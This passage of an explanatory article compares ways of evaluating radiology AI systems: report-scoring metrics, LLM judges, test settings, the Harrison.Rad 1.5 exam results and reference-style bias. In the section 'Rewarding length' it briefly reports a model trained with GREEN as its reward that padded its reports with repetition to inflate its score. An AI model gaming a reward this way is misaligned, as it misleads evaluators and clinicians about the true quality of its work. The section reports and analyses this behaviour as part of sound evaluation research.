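| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| RadGraph | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
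| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The older metrics do reasonably well on ReXVal, but Corbière and colleagues found that output length alone had a tau of 0.59 there, higher than RadGraph, ROUGE-L or BERTScore. On RadEvalExpert, length had a tau of 0.24, slightly above CRIMSON. Longer reports have more room for errors, so a metric can agree with error counts without detecting any errors. *RaTEScore* (2024) addressed this in its own test data by recording how many errors each text could have contained.

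MetricEval-BodyCT largely avoids the problem because the three versions of each report are about equally long. On this dataset, word count has a tau of only 0.02 with total errors, and the correlations for the word-based metrics fall to almost zero. RadMatch's lead here is therefore the most informative result in the table, though the same team built both the dataset and the metric.

An outside group has confirmed part of RadMatch's lead. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, ran RadMatch with a different judge on 200 of the RadEvalExpert reports. Its tau with significant errors was 0.49, compared with 0.19 for RadFact and 0.26 for their own metric. That metric uses Jev, a model that returns the probability that a report supports, contradicts or doesn't address a finding. Jev's judgments cost less than three cents per hundred reports.

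Huang and colleagues also found a reason why such tests underrate some metrics. The same Jev judgments had a tau of 0.32 when added up as errors but only 0.11 when converted into an F1 score. The radiologists supplied error counts, and a ratio such as F1 discards information about the report's length. GREEN's score is also a ratio, so its low tau on RadEvalExpert doesn't necessarily mean it recognises errors badly. On subsets of ReXVal, its plain error count agreed with radiologists better than its score did.

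When comparing a general-purpose model with a specialised one, it matters more whether a metric gives the better of two reports on the same patient a higher score. The evidence on this is much weaker. When Corbière and colleagues compared only reports on the same patient in RadEvalExpert, RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON shrank from 0.27 to 0.10. Huang and colleagues had only 69 such comparisons. Jev did better than RadMatch on these, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

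### Changing the judge

RadMatch's results in the table use Gemma 4 31B, an open model that runs on two consumer graphics cards. Corbière and colleagues also tried Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-35B, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-6 Astra and MedGemma 1.5 4B. All but MedGemma had a tau of 0.51 to 0.53 on RadEvalExpert and 0.40 to 0.48 on MetricEval-BodyCT. GPT-6 Astra was not clearly better than the open Qwen3.8-27B. MedGemma reached only 0.38 and 0.17 because its matching output often failed the program's checks.

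Judges that rank reports similarly can still count different numbers of errors. On MetricEval-BodyCT, RadMatch found an average of 2.18 errors per report with Gemma as the judge and 2.91 with GPT-4.1, a third more. A researcher who scored one system with Gemma and another with GPT-4.1 could mistake this gap for a difference in the systems' quality.

The same thing can happen when a company updates or withdraws the model behind an API. An open model avoids such version drift because researchers can keep using the same copy. Corbière and colleagues recommend publishing the version of RadMatch and the judge with every score. The judge's settings also affect the scores. When Huang and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B as the judge with random variation in its output switched on, only 10% of reports got identical RadMatch scores in all five runs. Switching it off raised this to 82%.

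Training a judge on radiologists' annotations can help too. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna and Wilkens, 2026) tested judges on several kinds of scan and body region. Light fine-tuning of an open Qwen model improved its correlation with radiologists by up to 25%.

### What the separate stages add

The single call in the table prompted Gemma only for the number of significant errors. It agreed with radiologists about as well as RadMatch did, and better on total errors in MetricEval-BodyCT, with a tau of 0.66 against 0.53. Splitting the work into stages therefore does not by itself make the score more accurate.

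The stages do help separate significant errors from trivial ones. Radiologists counted an average of 0.77 significant errors per report in MetricEval-BodyCT, and 2.64 errors in total. The single call was prompted to count only significant errors but returned an average of 2.40, and its counts followed the insignificant errors as closely as the significant ones. RadMatch returned 1.15, and its counts followed the significant errors much more closely. Gemma's random variation was on for the single call and off for RadMatch, so the comparison isn't perfectly even, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

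The other benefit is that RadMatch records its decisions. If a specialised model scores lower than a general-purpose one, researchers can see whether it missed findings or invented them, and a radiologist can overrule a particular decision. However, RadMatch is slow. On the two consumer graphics cards, it takes about 50 seconds to compare a pair of body CT reports when it processes one pair at a time.

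### Over-calling significance

In the audit mentioned earlier, three radiologists each reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 20 studies. They confirmed 98.5% of its matching decisions and agreed that 93.6% of the errors it counted were errors. But they upheld only 75 of the 100 errors it rated as significant. They downgraded 21 to insignificant and decided that 4 were not errors.

The radiologists also identified 13 significant errors that RadMatch had missed: it had classified 10 as insignificant and had not recorded the other 3. Their corrected total was 88, so RadMatch's total of 100 was only 14% too high, even though a quarter of the errors it classified as significant were wrongly classified.

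RadMatch doesn't overcount everywhere. On RadEvalExpert it found 2.18 significant errors per report, compared with the radiologists' 3.94.

Lu and colleagues found a stronger tendency to over-call when they asked LLMs to grade differences between reports directly. GPT-5.1 flagged 98.5% of the reports with a serious error but correctly classified only 42.5% of the harmless variations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more balanced, flagging 91.5% of the reports with a serious error and correctly classifying 84.0% of the harmless variations. Hulu-Med-32B, a medical model, caught every serious error but correctly classified only 23% of the harmless variations.

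These figures may exaggerate the problem, because the study's scoring rule counts a judge as correct on a harmless variation only if it lists at least one insignificant difference and no significant one. As written, the rule gives no credit to a judge that decides the two reports mean the same and lists no differences.

Lu and colleagues also tried a two-step prompt, in which the judge first lists the differences and then grades each one. This raised GPT-5.1's score on harmless variations to 69.5% but lowered Claude's to 51.0%. A prompt that works well with one judge may therefore not work with another.

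### Rewarding length

A metric can also fail when developers train a model to score well on it. Corbière and colleagues cite an experiment that used GREEN as the reward for training a chest X-ray model. The model's reports became up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition. GREEN's formula allows this because repeating a correct finding can add another match without adding an error.

To test the effect of padding, Corbière and colleagues repeated the full text of each ReXVal report. The average GREEN score rose by 0.08, while RadMatch's error count barely changed, because a repeated finding matches the same finding in the reference. Adding three vague abnormal findings to each report raised RadMatch's count by 2.3 errors. A model trained to minimise RadMatch's errors would therefore gain nothing from padding, though it might learn to leave out uncertain findings.

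### Physician rubrics

Physicians can instead grade outputs with a rubric, a list of criteria with a scale for each. *Expert-level vision-language foundation model for real-world radiology and comprehensive evaluation* (2024) used six criteria: readability, medical reasoning, missed findings, misdiagnosis, bias and clinical acceptability. A rubric can credit a good answer that is very different from the reference. But the study averaged the six ratings, so good readability can offset a misdiagnosis.

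Because physicians' time is expensive, researchers often have an LLM judge apply the rubric. Harrison.ai did this for a simulated radiology exam in which each case was worth up to five marks, mostly for the diagnosis. Before relying on such marks, researchers need to compare a sample with physicians' marks, and the definition of agreement can make the judge look better than it is. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), an LLM judge and clinicians graded the same case reports on 30 occasions, and the researchers counted a difference of up to two points as agreement. By that standard, two sets of random marks would agree 76% of the time on a five-point scale and 44% of the time on a ten-point scale. The researchers also calculated weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

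An LLM judge may be reliable on some criteria and not on others. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five LLM judges with clinicians in which even the best judge matched the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Combining the judges into a jury helped little. The paper therefore recommends checking the judge against physicians separately for each criterion, since a judge that can identify a complete answer may still miss unsafe treatment advice.

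## Giving both kinds of system a fair test

Even an accurate scoring method gives a misleading result if one system ran under worse conditions than the other. A frontier model may lose points because the researchers switched off its reasoning, and a specialised model may lose them because the prompt required an unfamiliar format. Researchers can keep some conditions the same for both systems, but they have to disclose those that differ so that readers can judge the effect on the scores.

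### Conditions that change the score

A model's name often doesn't identify the exact version. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, point out that a chatbot labelled "gpt-4o" could be running any of several versions, which OpenAI could switch without notice. A chatbot also uses earlier questions in a conversation as context, while an API treats each question separately unless the tester includes the earlier ones. Their checklist includes the exact version, the date of access, the prompts, the settings that control randomness and any overlap between test and training data. The *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) has 44 items and also covers tool use.

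Most published studies fall well short of this. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies from late 2022 to the end of 2024. Only 27.6% gave the exact model version, 35.8% gave the date of access, 41.1% gave the full prompts, and 16.7% gave settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The share giving full prompts fell from 51.6% before a major reporting guideline came out in July 2024 to 30.3% afterwards.

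Many frontier models can reason through a problem before answering, and the tester chooses how much reasoning to allow. Datta and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the 50 RadLE cases at low, medium and high effort. It scored 25%, 25% and 26%, while the average time per case rose from 10 to 66 seconds. Extra reasoning probably can't make up for misreading the image. But these results don't cover switching reasoning off, which may have a larger effect. In *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), a non-medical test of mental imagery, GPT-5's average score was 3.35 at high effort and 2.04 at the minimal setting.

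Testers also limit the length of the output. With many reasoning models, the hidden reasoning counts towards this limit, so a limit that looks generous may cut off the answer.

For scans, the number of slices and their resolution matter too. *ClinFusion* (Yuan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared its own medical model, also called ClinFusion, with frontier models and other medical models. By default, models received 32 slices of each CT or MRI scan, shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels. One rival, Hulu-Med, received every slice because its official code works that way. Identical inputs can be unfair to a frontier model that can handle many large images, because it gets no benefit from that ability if it receives a few small ones. The best solution is to run the test twice, once with the same inputs for every system and once with the inputs each maker recommends. The same applies to X-rays, where some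 models accept only one view of a patient and others accept several.

Small changes to a prompt can affect a system's results. Park and colleagues cite a radiology study of LI-RADS, a scale for the risk of liver cancer, in which replacing "Calculate the LI-RADS category" with "Determine the LI-RADS category" changed the outputs substantially. Developers have usually had months to learn which prompts suit their model. It is fairer to give every system the same number of attempts to find a good prompt, using cases outside the test set. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt can also show a frontier model the expected wording and length, which reduces reference-style mismatch without fine-tuning.

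Giving models the patient's history can change the gap between their scores. When Yuan and colleagues included the reason for the scan and the areas to focus on, ClinFusion wrote better reports than Lingshu, another medical model. Without this information, both models scored lower and their scores were nearly equal. The reference reports covered only some parts of the body, so models lost points for describing anything else. The "areas to focus on" identified the parts that the reference covered, but a doctor's request doesn't always do that.

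Finally, researchers have to decide what to do with malformed answers. MedGemma 1.5 4B followed the required format in only 27.4% of Yuan and colleagues' formatting tests, compared with 96.0% for GPT-5.2. On PMC-VQA, a set of four-option image questions, MedGemma scored 18.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers checked its outputs by hand and attributed the low score to formatting errors. Medical training can cause this problem. Two versions of Lingshu, a medical model built from general Qwen models, followed the format 80.4% and 82.6% of the time, substantially less often than the Qwen models did.

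Counting malformed answers as wrong makes sense for a hospital whose software would reject them. To measure medical knowledge, it is better to have a person or an LLM extract the intended answer. Publishing both scores and the number of malformed answers lets readers use whichever score they need.

### Four comparisons

Researchers compare general-purpose and specialised systems in four main ways, which answer different questions:

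| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf specialised model against off-the-shelf frontier model | Which product works better as supplied? |
| Zero-shot frontier model against a model fine-tuned on the task | How much are labelled examples of the task worth? |
| The same base model with and without medical training | Did medical training cause the improvement? |
| Frontier model with specialised tools against the tools alone | Does the frontier model add anything? |

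ClinFusion's smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, beat Gemini 3 Flash by 16 percentage points on a set of multiple-choice questions about abdominal scans. Someone choosing between these two products for that task can use the result directly. But it doesn't show that medical training caused the difference, and it is only weak evidence of how Google's more capable Pro models would perform.

A hospital can compare a zero-shot model with a fine-tuned one to find out whether collecting labels is worth the cost. The surgical detector's lead over zero-shot frontier models comes from this kind of comparison. Researchers could test whether small detectors are inherently better at recognising instruments by fine-tuning a general-purpose model on the same labelled video frames. They could also measure how the gap changes with the number of labelled examples.

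Few comparisons isolate the effect of medical training as well as the one between MedGemma and Gemma 3. ClinFusion also starts from a general model, Qwen, but adds image encoders, so its gains over Qwen can't all be credited to medical data. Comparisons can also underestimate the effect of medical training, because a model such as Lingshu may learn more medicine and still lose points for formatting.

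A frontier model can also call specialised models as tools. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) describes MedRAX, which does this for chest X-rays, and notes that there is less evidence for CT, MRI and pathology. If the frontier model merely repeats a detector's answer, the combination will score the same as the detector. A useful test therefore needs separate scores for the frontier model, the tools and the combination.

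The score for the tools alone depends on how the tester chooses between tools that disagree. In *Picking the Right Specialist*, Saha, Strong and colleagues (2026) assembled 55 chest X-ray models and trained a selector to choose one for each question. The selector did better than the individual models at disease detection. Choosing at random sometimes did worse than using a single model, which is expected because random choice scores about the average of the pool.

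They also calculated an "oracle" score, which counts a question as correct if any of the available models got it right. Suppose two detectors are each right on 70 of 100 X-rays, and both are right on the same 55. The oracle scores 85, while choosing a detector at random for each X-ray averages 70. An agent that scores 75 beats both detectors but achieves only a third of the possible gain. With many tools, the oracle becomes unrealistic, because if 17 tools guessed "yes" or "no" at random, at least one would almost always be right.

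The comparison between Saha and colleagues' selector and its tools isn't quite even, because the selector was trained on examples from the same datasets as the test questions, while the disease-detection models were new to those datasets. Fine-tuning one of the detectors on the same examples would show how much of the gain came from choosing well among the tools. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (2026) also trains an agent to recognise which tools are reliable for which questions. In one example, the agent correctly accepted MedGemma's answer over Lingshu's, even though Lingshu gave a more detailed justification.

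Tools raised the smaller ClinFusion's score by 12.4 points on one set of chest X-ray reports, but by only 2.2 to 5.5 points on multiple-choice questions about scans. A table that compares a system with tools to one without them therefore needs to make clear which system had them.

### The Harrison.Rad 1.5 examination

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, which harrison.ai published in July 2026, contains one of the widest gaps in favour of a specialised system. The company trained the model on about 6.5 million imaging studies. It then built a simulation of an examination that UK radiologists take to qualify, because the real papers are not public. The company says the cases came from outside sources and were not used in training.

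The current Short Cases format has 25 abnormal X-rays per sheet and a maximum of 125 marks. Harrison.ai ran 16 sheets, with an LLM judge awarding the marks. It estimated a pass mark for each sheet with the Angoff method, in which examiners judge how a barely competent candidate would do on each question. The pass marks averaged 73.2.

The company also ran 70 sheets of Rapid Reporting, a format the examiners retired in 2025. Each sheet has 30 X-rays, about half of them normal, and a candidate has to get at least 27 completely right to pass.

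The strongest configuration on Short Cases, Harrison.Rad 1.5+, is an agentic system. It always uses Harrison.Rad 1.5 and can also use the company's other models.

| System | Short Cases: sheets passed | Short Cases: median score | Short Cases: average score | Rapid Reporting: sheets passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5+ | 62.5% | 86.5 | 74.8 | 15.7% |
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | 50.0% | 73.5 | 63.5 | 24.3% |
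| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 44.0 | 44.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 38.0 | 36.9 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 23.0 | 23.6 | 0% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0% | 18.0 | 21.7 | 0% |

In *Domain Beats Generalist Where It Counts*, Seah, the company's chief medical officer, uses the medians of 86.5 and 44 to argue for specialised models in radiology. Seah attributes the 86.5 to Harrison.Rad 1.5, but the agentic system achieved that score. The model on its own had a median of 73.5, almost exactly the average pass mark. Seah acknowledges, however, that the result is internal, that the company has not released the examination and that outsiders have not yet scrutinised the model.

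The agentic system passed 10 of the 16 sheets (62.5%), with a 95% interval of 39% to 82%. For a system that passed none, the interval is 0% to 19%. Chance therefore doesn't explain the gap between the agentic system and the frontier models, but it could easily explain the agentic system's lead over the plain model, which passed 8.

The pass mark is uncertain. When the company's radiologists checked it, their cut-off was "significantly lower (~50%)". If this means 50% of the available marks, the pass mark would be 62.5, and the frontier models' medians would still be well below it. If it means half the estimated pass mark, it would be about 37, and the median scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash would both be passes.

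### What the settings can explain

The models ran under different conditions:

| Model | Reasoning | Output limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | – | 300 tokens |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 512 tokens |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Medium | 512 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Provider's default | 100 tokens |
| MedGemma 27B | – | 500 tokens |

Claude's limit is the hardest to defend, since 100 tokens is only about 75 English words. Elsewhere in the technical report, harrison.ai prints longer answers from Claude to a few example cases. In one, a chest X-ray showed cancer that had spread to the lungs. Given the patient's history, Claude diagnosed this correctly, but it described the rest of the image first and mentioned metastases only after more than 100 words. The examination's limit would have cut the answer off before the diagnosis, which carries most of the marks. Claude may have answered more briefly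 in the examination, so it would be useful to know how many of its answers reached the limit.

The limit probably doesn't fully explain Claude's result. MedGemma scored even lower with a limit five times as high, and Claude also did badly on multiple-choice questions, which need only a short answer.

It is harder to estimate what GPT-5.4 lost by running without reasoning. Its average score would have to rise by 64% to reach the average pass mark. GPT-5 happened to gain the same percentage between minimal and high effort in the mental-imagery test, but that test is too different from reading X-rays to predict the effect. The RadLE results suggest that reasoning helps little with images like these. Gemini scored lower than GPT-5.4 despite using reasoning, but the reasoning may have used some of its 512 tokens, leaving fewer for the answer.

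Harrison.Rad 1.5+ averaged 30 marks more than GPT-5.4, and the plain model, without the agentic components, averaged 19 more. Those components therefore account for about 11 of the 30 marks, although this is a rough figure because it is based on 16 sheets. The plain model's lead is still large, and the 95% interval for its average (52.6 to 73.5) doesn't overlap with GPT-5.4's (39.2 to 50.0).

The additional components did not always help. In Rapid Reporting, the agentic system passed fewer sheets than the plain model. Harrison.ai attributes this to the agentic system's more detailed answers, which lose marks on normal X-rays. On another of the company's internal question sets, the agentic system scored 46.6%, compared with 66.6% for the plain model. If more elaborate answers can lower the score of the company's own system this much, they may also have lowered the frontier models' scores a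 lot.

### The closed questions

Harrison.ai also tested the models on more than 16,000 closed questions, in which the model chooses from fixed options. A language model wrote the questions from case data, and radiologists reviewed them. Length and style hardly affect these scores:

| Question | Guessing | Harrison.Rad 1.5 | Harrison.Rad 1.5+ | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
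| Diagnosis | 25.0% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 77.6% | 67.9% | 59.9% |
| Is a finding present? | 50.0% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 73.0% | 77.1% | 58.1% |
| Normal or abnormal? | 50.0% | 82.8% | 78.3% | 70.6% | 66.2% | 56.6% |
| Which side? | 33.3% | 85.4% | 85.5% | 88.2% | 80.0% | 77.3% |

GPT-5.4 was almost level with the agentic system on diagnosis, and it had the highest score on laterality, meaning which side of the body a finding is on. Its lead on laterality was less than three points on 534 questions, so it could be due to chance. Harrison.Rad 1.5 was clearly better than GPT-5.4 at deciding whether an X-ray was normal.

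One explanation is that GPT-5.4 can often locate or identify an abnormality when the question points to it, but is worse at detecting one unprompted. Short Cases requires the model to detect abnormalities unprompted, so the gap there would be wider even with ideal settings.

The diagnosis questions may also be partly answerable from their text. MedGemma 27B scored 79.3% on them but only 51.3% on whether a finding was present, barely better than guessing. A model that couldn't detect the findings would be unlikely to diagnose X-rays well from the images alone. However, the smaller MedGemma scored 76.5% on the questions about findings, so the larger one may just have had trouble with the format of those questions.

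Harrison.ai restricted its own models' output on closed questions to a valid structure, so they could not give a malformed answer. But an LLM judge checked answers that didn't match an option exactly, which probably prevented most unfair losses for the other models.

The closed questions also help explain the Rapid Reporting results. Suppose two systems classify X-rays as normal or abnormal with 82.8% and 70.6% accuracy, the scores of Harrison.Rad 1.5 and GPT-5.4. If each X-ray is an independent trial and there are no other sources of error, the chance of getting at least 27 of 30 right is about 22% for the first system and 1% for the second. The actual pass rates were 24.3% and 0%. The cases differed, so the close match is partly luck, but the calculation shows how a high pass mark can make a system that is 12 points less accurate appear to fail completely.

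Together, the results make it likely that Harrison.Rad 1.5 reads X-rays better than these frontier models did as tested. They don't show how much better, because the examination exaggerates the gap by an unknown amount.

### Reruns that would settle it

The cheapest rerun would use the same X-rays and prompts but give GPT-5.4 and Claude high reasoning effort and several thousand output tokens. If GPT-5.4 still averaged about 45 marks, the settings would not explain its failure. If it averaged in the 60s, most of the gap between it and the plain Harrison.Rad model would disappear.

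In a second rerun, every system would answer in the same format, with a short list of findings and a single diagnosis. Radiologists would mark a sample without knowing which system wrote each answer, to check that the LLM judge did not favour one style. Running the examination without the X-rays would show how many marks came from the text alone.

The company could separate the effect of the model from that of the agentic design by giving GPT-5.4 the same component models that Harrison.Rad 1.5+ uses, and by scoring those component models without GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 with the component models did as well as Harrison.Rad 1.5+, hospitals might get the same benefit from a frontier model connected to good specialised tools.

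An outside group should run these tests and include newer frontier models. Harrison.ai could keep the cases secret by scoring submitted answers itself, as the RadLE team does, or by giving the cases to a neutral organisation. Independent radiologists have compared reports from the earlier Harrison.Rad 1 with those from other systems, but that study can't be used to validate the new model's examination results.

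### Reading a comparison table

These questions catch most unfair comparisons:

- Who ran the test, and did they build one of the systems? Developers know how to get the best from their own model and choose which results to publish.
- Which versions did they test, and when? A win over a maker's cheaper or older model may not hold for its best one.
- What were the reasoning settings and output limits, and how many answers were cut off?
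- Did every system receive the same images, views and patient history, in a form it could use?
- Which systems had trained on the task or on data from the same source, and did the others get worked examples?
- Does any row describe a pipeline or an agent with tools? If so, look for the scores of its parts.
- How did the scoring treat refusals and malformed answers?
- Does the table give pass rates without the underlying scores? A small difference in accuracy near the pass mark can produce a large difference in passes.

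## Telling a difference in style from a difference in clinical quality

Two systems can run under the same conditions and still describe the same X-ray very differently. If one writes more like the hospital that supplied the reference reports, it gains a scoring advantage unrelated to how well it reads images. Several tests can estimate how much of the score gap comes from this reference-style mismatch.

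### How the mismatch arises

A model trained on one hospital's reports learns to recognise disease, but it also learns the hospital's stock phrases, the usual length of a report, the order in which the radiologists describe the organs and which normal findings they leave out. Some developers want this. Northwestern University's *New AI transforms radiology with speed, accuracy never seen before* (2025) describes an in-house model that drafts reports "in the radiologists' own reporting style", which saves editing for the people who sign them. On a benchmark made from Northwestern's past reports, matching that style would also raise the model's score.

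*Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports* (2026) gives an idea of how much a hospital's style can affect a model's scores. Li, Renner and colleagues had a language model list the habits that pairs of Stanford chest X-ray reports shared, such as section order and concise description. They added these habits to the prompt and fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma on 25,245 X-rays with their reports. On 2,000 new X-rays, MedGemma's BLEU score rose from 0.006 to 0.308 and its ROUGE-L score from 0.171 to 0.484.

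The fine-tuned model wrote its reports in five fixed sections, and the original model did not. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to style. The model may also have learned to read X-rays better, which they can't rule out because they measured only word overlap, but the original model's score of 0.006 mainly reflects its different format.

General-purpose models have no house style to copy, and they tend to explain and list points. Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, had one write the impressions for 200 CT reports on cancer patients. Its impressions averaged 75 words and 6.3 separate points, compared with 41 words and 2.9 points for those by the original radiologists.

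Training a model on medical data doesn't guarantee that it writes like a radiologist either. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared radiologists' reports on emergency patients with reports from five medical models. The median length was 5 words for the radiologists' reports, 19 for MAIRA-2's, 32 for Lingshu's and 275 for MedGemma's. The prompts probably caused some of this difference. MedGemma's prompt was just "Describe this X-ray", while Lingshu's asked for findings and an impression.

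Length alone can sharply lower a word-overlap score. Even if a 275-word report contained every word of a five-word reference, its precision would be 5/275 and its F1 about 0.04.

### What can differ

An output can differ from the reference in wording, format, level of detail, terminology or register, which is the choice between language for experts and language for patients. These examples are invented:

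| Difference | Reference | Output | Matters clinically if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "No pleural effusion" | "The pleural spaces are clear" | the new wording changes how certain the finding sounds |
| Format | Diagnosis on the first line | Same diagnosis after a long description | the reader misses something urgent |
| Level of detail | "Lungs clear" | A list of eight normal structures | the shorter text omits the answer to the doctor's question |
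| Terminology | "Airspace opacification" | "Consolidation" | one term is broader than the other |
| Register | "Cardiomegaly" | "The heart is larger than normal" | the plain version loses a detail that the reader needs |

A difference is clinical if it might change what the reader of the report does. Judging this takes medical knowledge. In examples from Lu and colleagues, shortening "left upper lobe nodule" to "pulmonary nodule" is a serious error because the next doctor no longer knows where to look. Replacing "hepatic lesion in segment 7" with "right hepatic lobe lesion" is harmless, although the segment number might matter to a surgeon planning to remove the lesion.

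The tests below start with the cheapest and end with the most expensive.

### Giving the general-purpose model the format

The simplest test is to describe the reference format to the general-purpose model, show it a few sample reports from patients outside the test set, and run the benchmark again. If most of the gap in scores disappears, most of it was probably due to style.

Instructions without samples may not be enough to control a model's style. Phadke and colleagues gave their general-purpose model more than a dozen rules for writing a good impression, but no samples. A member of the team told TechTarget that generic models were very verbose even when specifically told to be concise.

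Sample reports can change a model's style without raising its score. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model imitated a few of a radiologist's reports. Readers could not tell its reports from genuine ones in over 75% of cases, yet the standard text metrics did not improve. A gap in scores that remains after a model has seen samples may therefore still come from wording. If the gap closes, the cause may not be style alone, because the samples also show which findings are common at the hospital, which can help the model guess.

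### Rewriting both outputs

A more direct test removes the difference in style from the outputs. A language model rewrites both systems' reports in the same style, keeping every finding, and the researchers score the rewritten reports with the same metric as before. The rewriting model must not see the image or the reference, because it could then correct mistakes.

Suppose a hospital compares two models on 200 chest X-rays, using a text metric that runs from 0 to 1. The numbers are invented:

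| | Specialised model | General-purpose model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Reports rewritten in one style | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.05 |

The share of the gap that came from form is:

(0.15 − 0.05) / 0.15 = 0.67

So two thirds of the gap was due to form, provided that the rewriting left the findings unchanged. Radiologists can check this by comparing the findings in a sample of reports before and after rewriting, including each finding's side, size and certainty. If the rewriting model dropped some of the general-purpose model's false findings, part of the improvement came from correcting clinical errors. Suppose restoring those findings lowers the general-purpose model's score from 0.53 to 0.49. The gap after rewriting is then 0.09, and form accounts for only 40% of the original difference.

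The remaining gap may reflect style rather than clinical quality. The rewriting has to keep every normal finding, so a long report stays fairly long and may still score lower for the extra detail.

Rewriting only the general-purpose model's reports would be unfair, because the specialised model would keep any scoring advantage from matching the house style. The target style can also affect the results. Jeong and colleagues changed a ranking by restyling reports, so it is worth repeating the test in a second style, with the references rewritten to match.

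### How metrics respond to rephrasing

In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) measured how much rephrasing alone changes scores on eight common metrics. They built seven report generators for chest CT scans, using the same image encoder but different language models. They then instructed Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to rephrase the generated reports while preserving the clinical content.

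Scores on the four text-similarity metrics, which include BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, fell by 1% to 49%. Changes in RadGraph scores ranged from a 42% fall to a 69% rise, depending on which generator had written the reports. If two generators had both started at 0.20, changes of that size would leave one at 0.12 and the other at 0.34. Faithful rephrasing can't make the findings more accurate, so the 69% rise means either that style affects RadGraph scores or that Llama changed the content. The researchers did not have the edits checked independently, so either is possible.

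GREEN and CRG, a metric that compares which abnormalities two reports mention, changed the least. But a metric that gave every report the same score would not change at all, so stability is only useful in a metric that also detects errors. When Sharma and colleagues inserted multiple errors into the reference reports, GREEN fell by 0.61 and RadGraph by 0.40, while BERTScore fell by only 0.02. They also had experts rate 175 reports on which the metrics had disagreed most. GREEN's ranking correlated with the experts' at 0.70 (1 would mean the same order), RadGraph's at 0.53 and the text-similarity metrics' at 0.26 to 0.35. Although CRG was stable, its correlation with the experts' ranking was negative.

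GREEN's result may not carry over to other reports. Only two reviewers took part, and GREEN agreed with radiologists much less on the altered CT reports in MetricEval-BodyCT.

Lu and colleagues measured the two abilities separately on their 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. They call the share of serious errors that a metric catches its discrimination, and the share of harmless variations that it tolerates its robustness:

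| Metric or judge | Discrimination | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| RadFact | 80.0% | 56.0% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| Lingshu-32B as judge | 99.5% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 96.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 78.5% | 70.5% |

A judge with low robustness unfairly penalises whichever system writes less like the reference. Suppose a general-purpose model's reports are all clinically equivalent to the references but worded differently. A judge with the 42.5% robustness that GPT-5.1 had in this test would reject 57.5% of them. A specialised model that reproduced the references' wording would avoid most of these false rejections. The true rejection rate may be lower because of the flaw in the study's scoring rule described earlier.

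The last row of the table shows that training can reduce the problem, although the trained model missed more errors. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 4,000 pairs of reports, half with a serious error and half with a harmless change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the altered reports, using descriptions of each type of error that it had derived from the test cases. It was told not to reuse those cases, but the training may still have helped more on this test than it would on others.

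### Scoring by finding

Finding-level scoring shows which kinds of error make up the gap. In the invented example, suppose that it counts these errors on the 200 X-rays, leaving out any that would not affect the patient's care:

| | Missed findings | Findings not in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised model | 24 | 10 |
| General-purpose model | 26 | 28 |

The two models miss about the same number of findings. The difference comes from findings that the general-purpose model reports but the reference doesn't. Long reports are more likely to contain such findings.

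Some of these extra findings may be real, since reports omit findings, and a radiologist has to look at the images to find out. If 12 of the general-purpose model's 28 extra findings are real, and 3 of the specialised model's 10, the models have 16 and 7 false findings, and the difference between them falls from 18 to 9. It could shrink further if the specialised model missed some of the 12 real findings, because comparing its output with the reference would not show findings that both left out.

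### Scoring a second expert

The researchers can also ask another radiologist to report on the same X-rays without seeing the references, then score those reports the same way as the model's. Suppose this radiologist scores 0.50, below the specialised model's 0.60. Unless other evidence shows that the model reads X-rays better than radiologists do, it more likely scored higher because it is better at imitating the references.

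It helps to recruit one group of radiologists from the hospital that supplied the references and another from elsewhere. If the two groups are equally skilled and score 0.58 and 0.48, the 0.10 difference is a rough estimate of how much the house style raises a score on this metric. The general-purpose model's 0.45 would then look much less like a clinical failure. Including several radiologists in each group would reduce the risk that one person's habits or mistakes distort the estimate.

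### Letting clinicians judge

All the tests above rely on the reference. The most direct evidence comes from clinicians who look at the image and judge each report without seeing the reference or knowing who wrote the report. If they saw the reference, they might mark any departure from it as an error.

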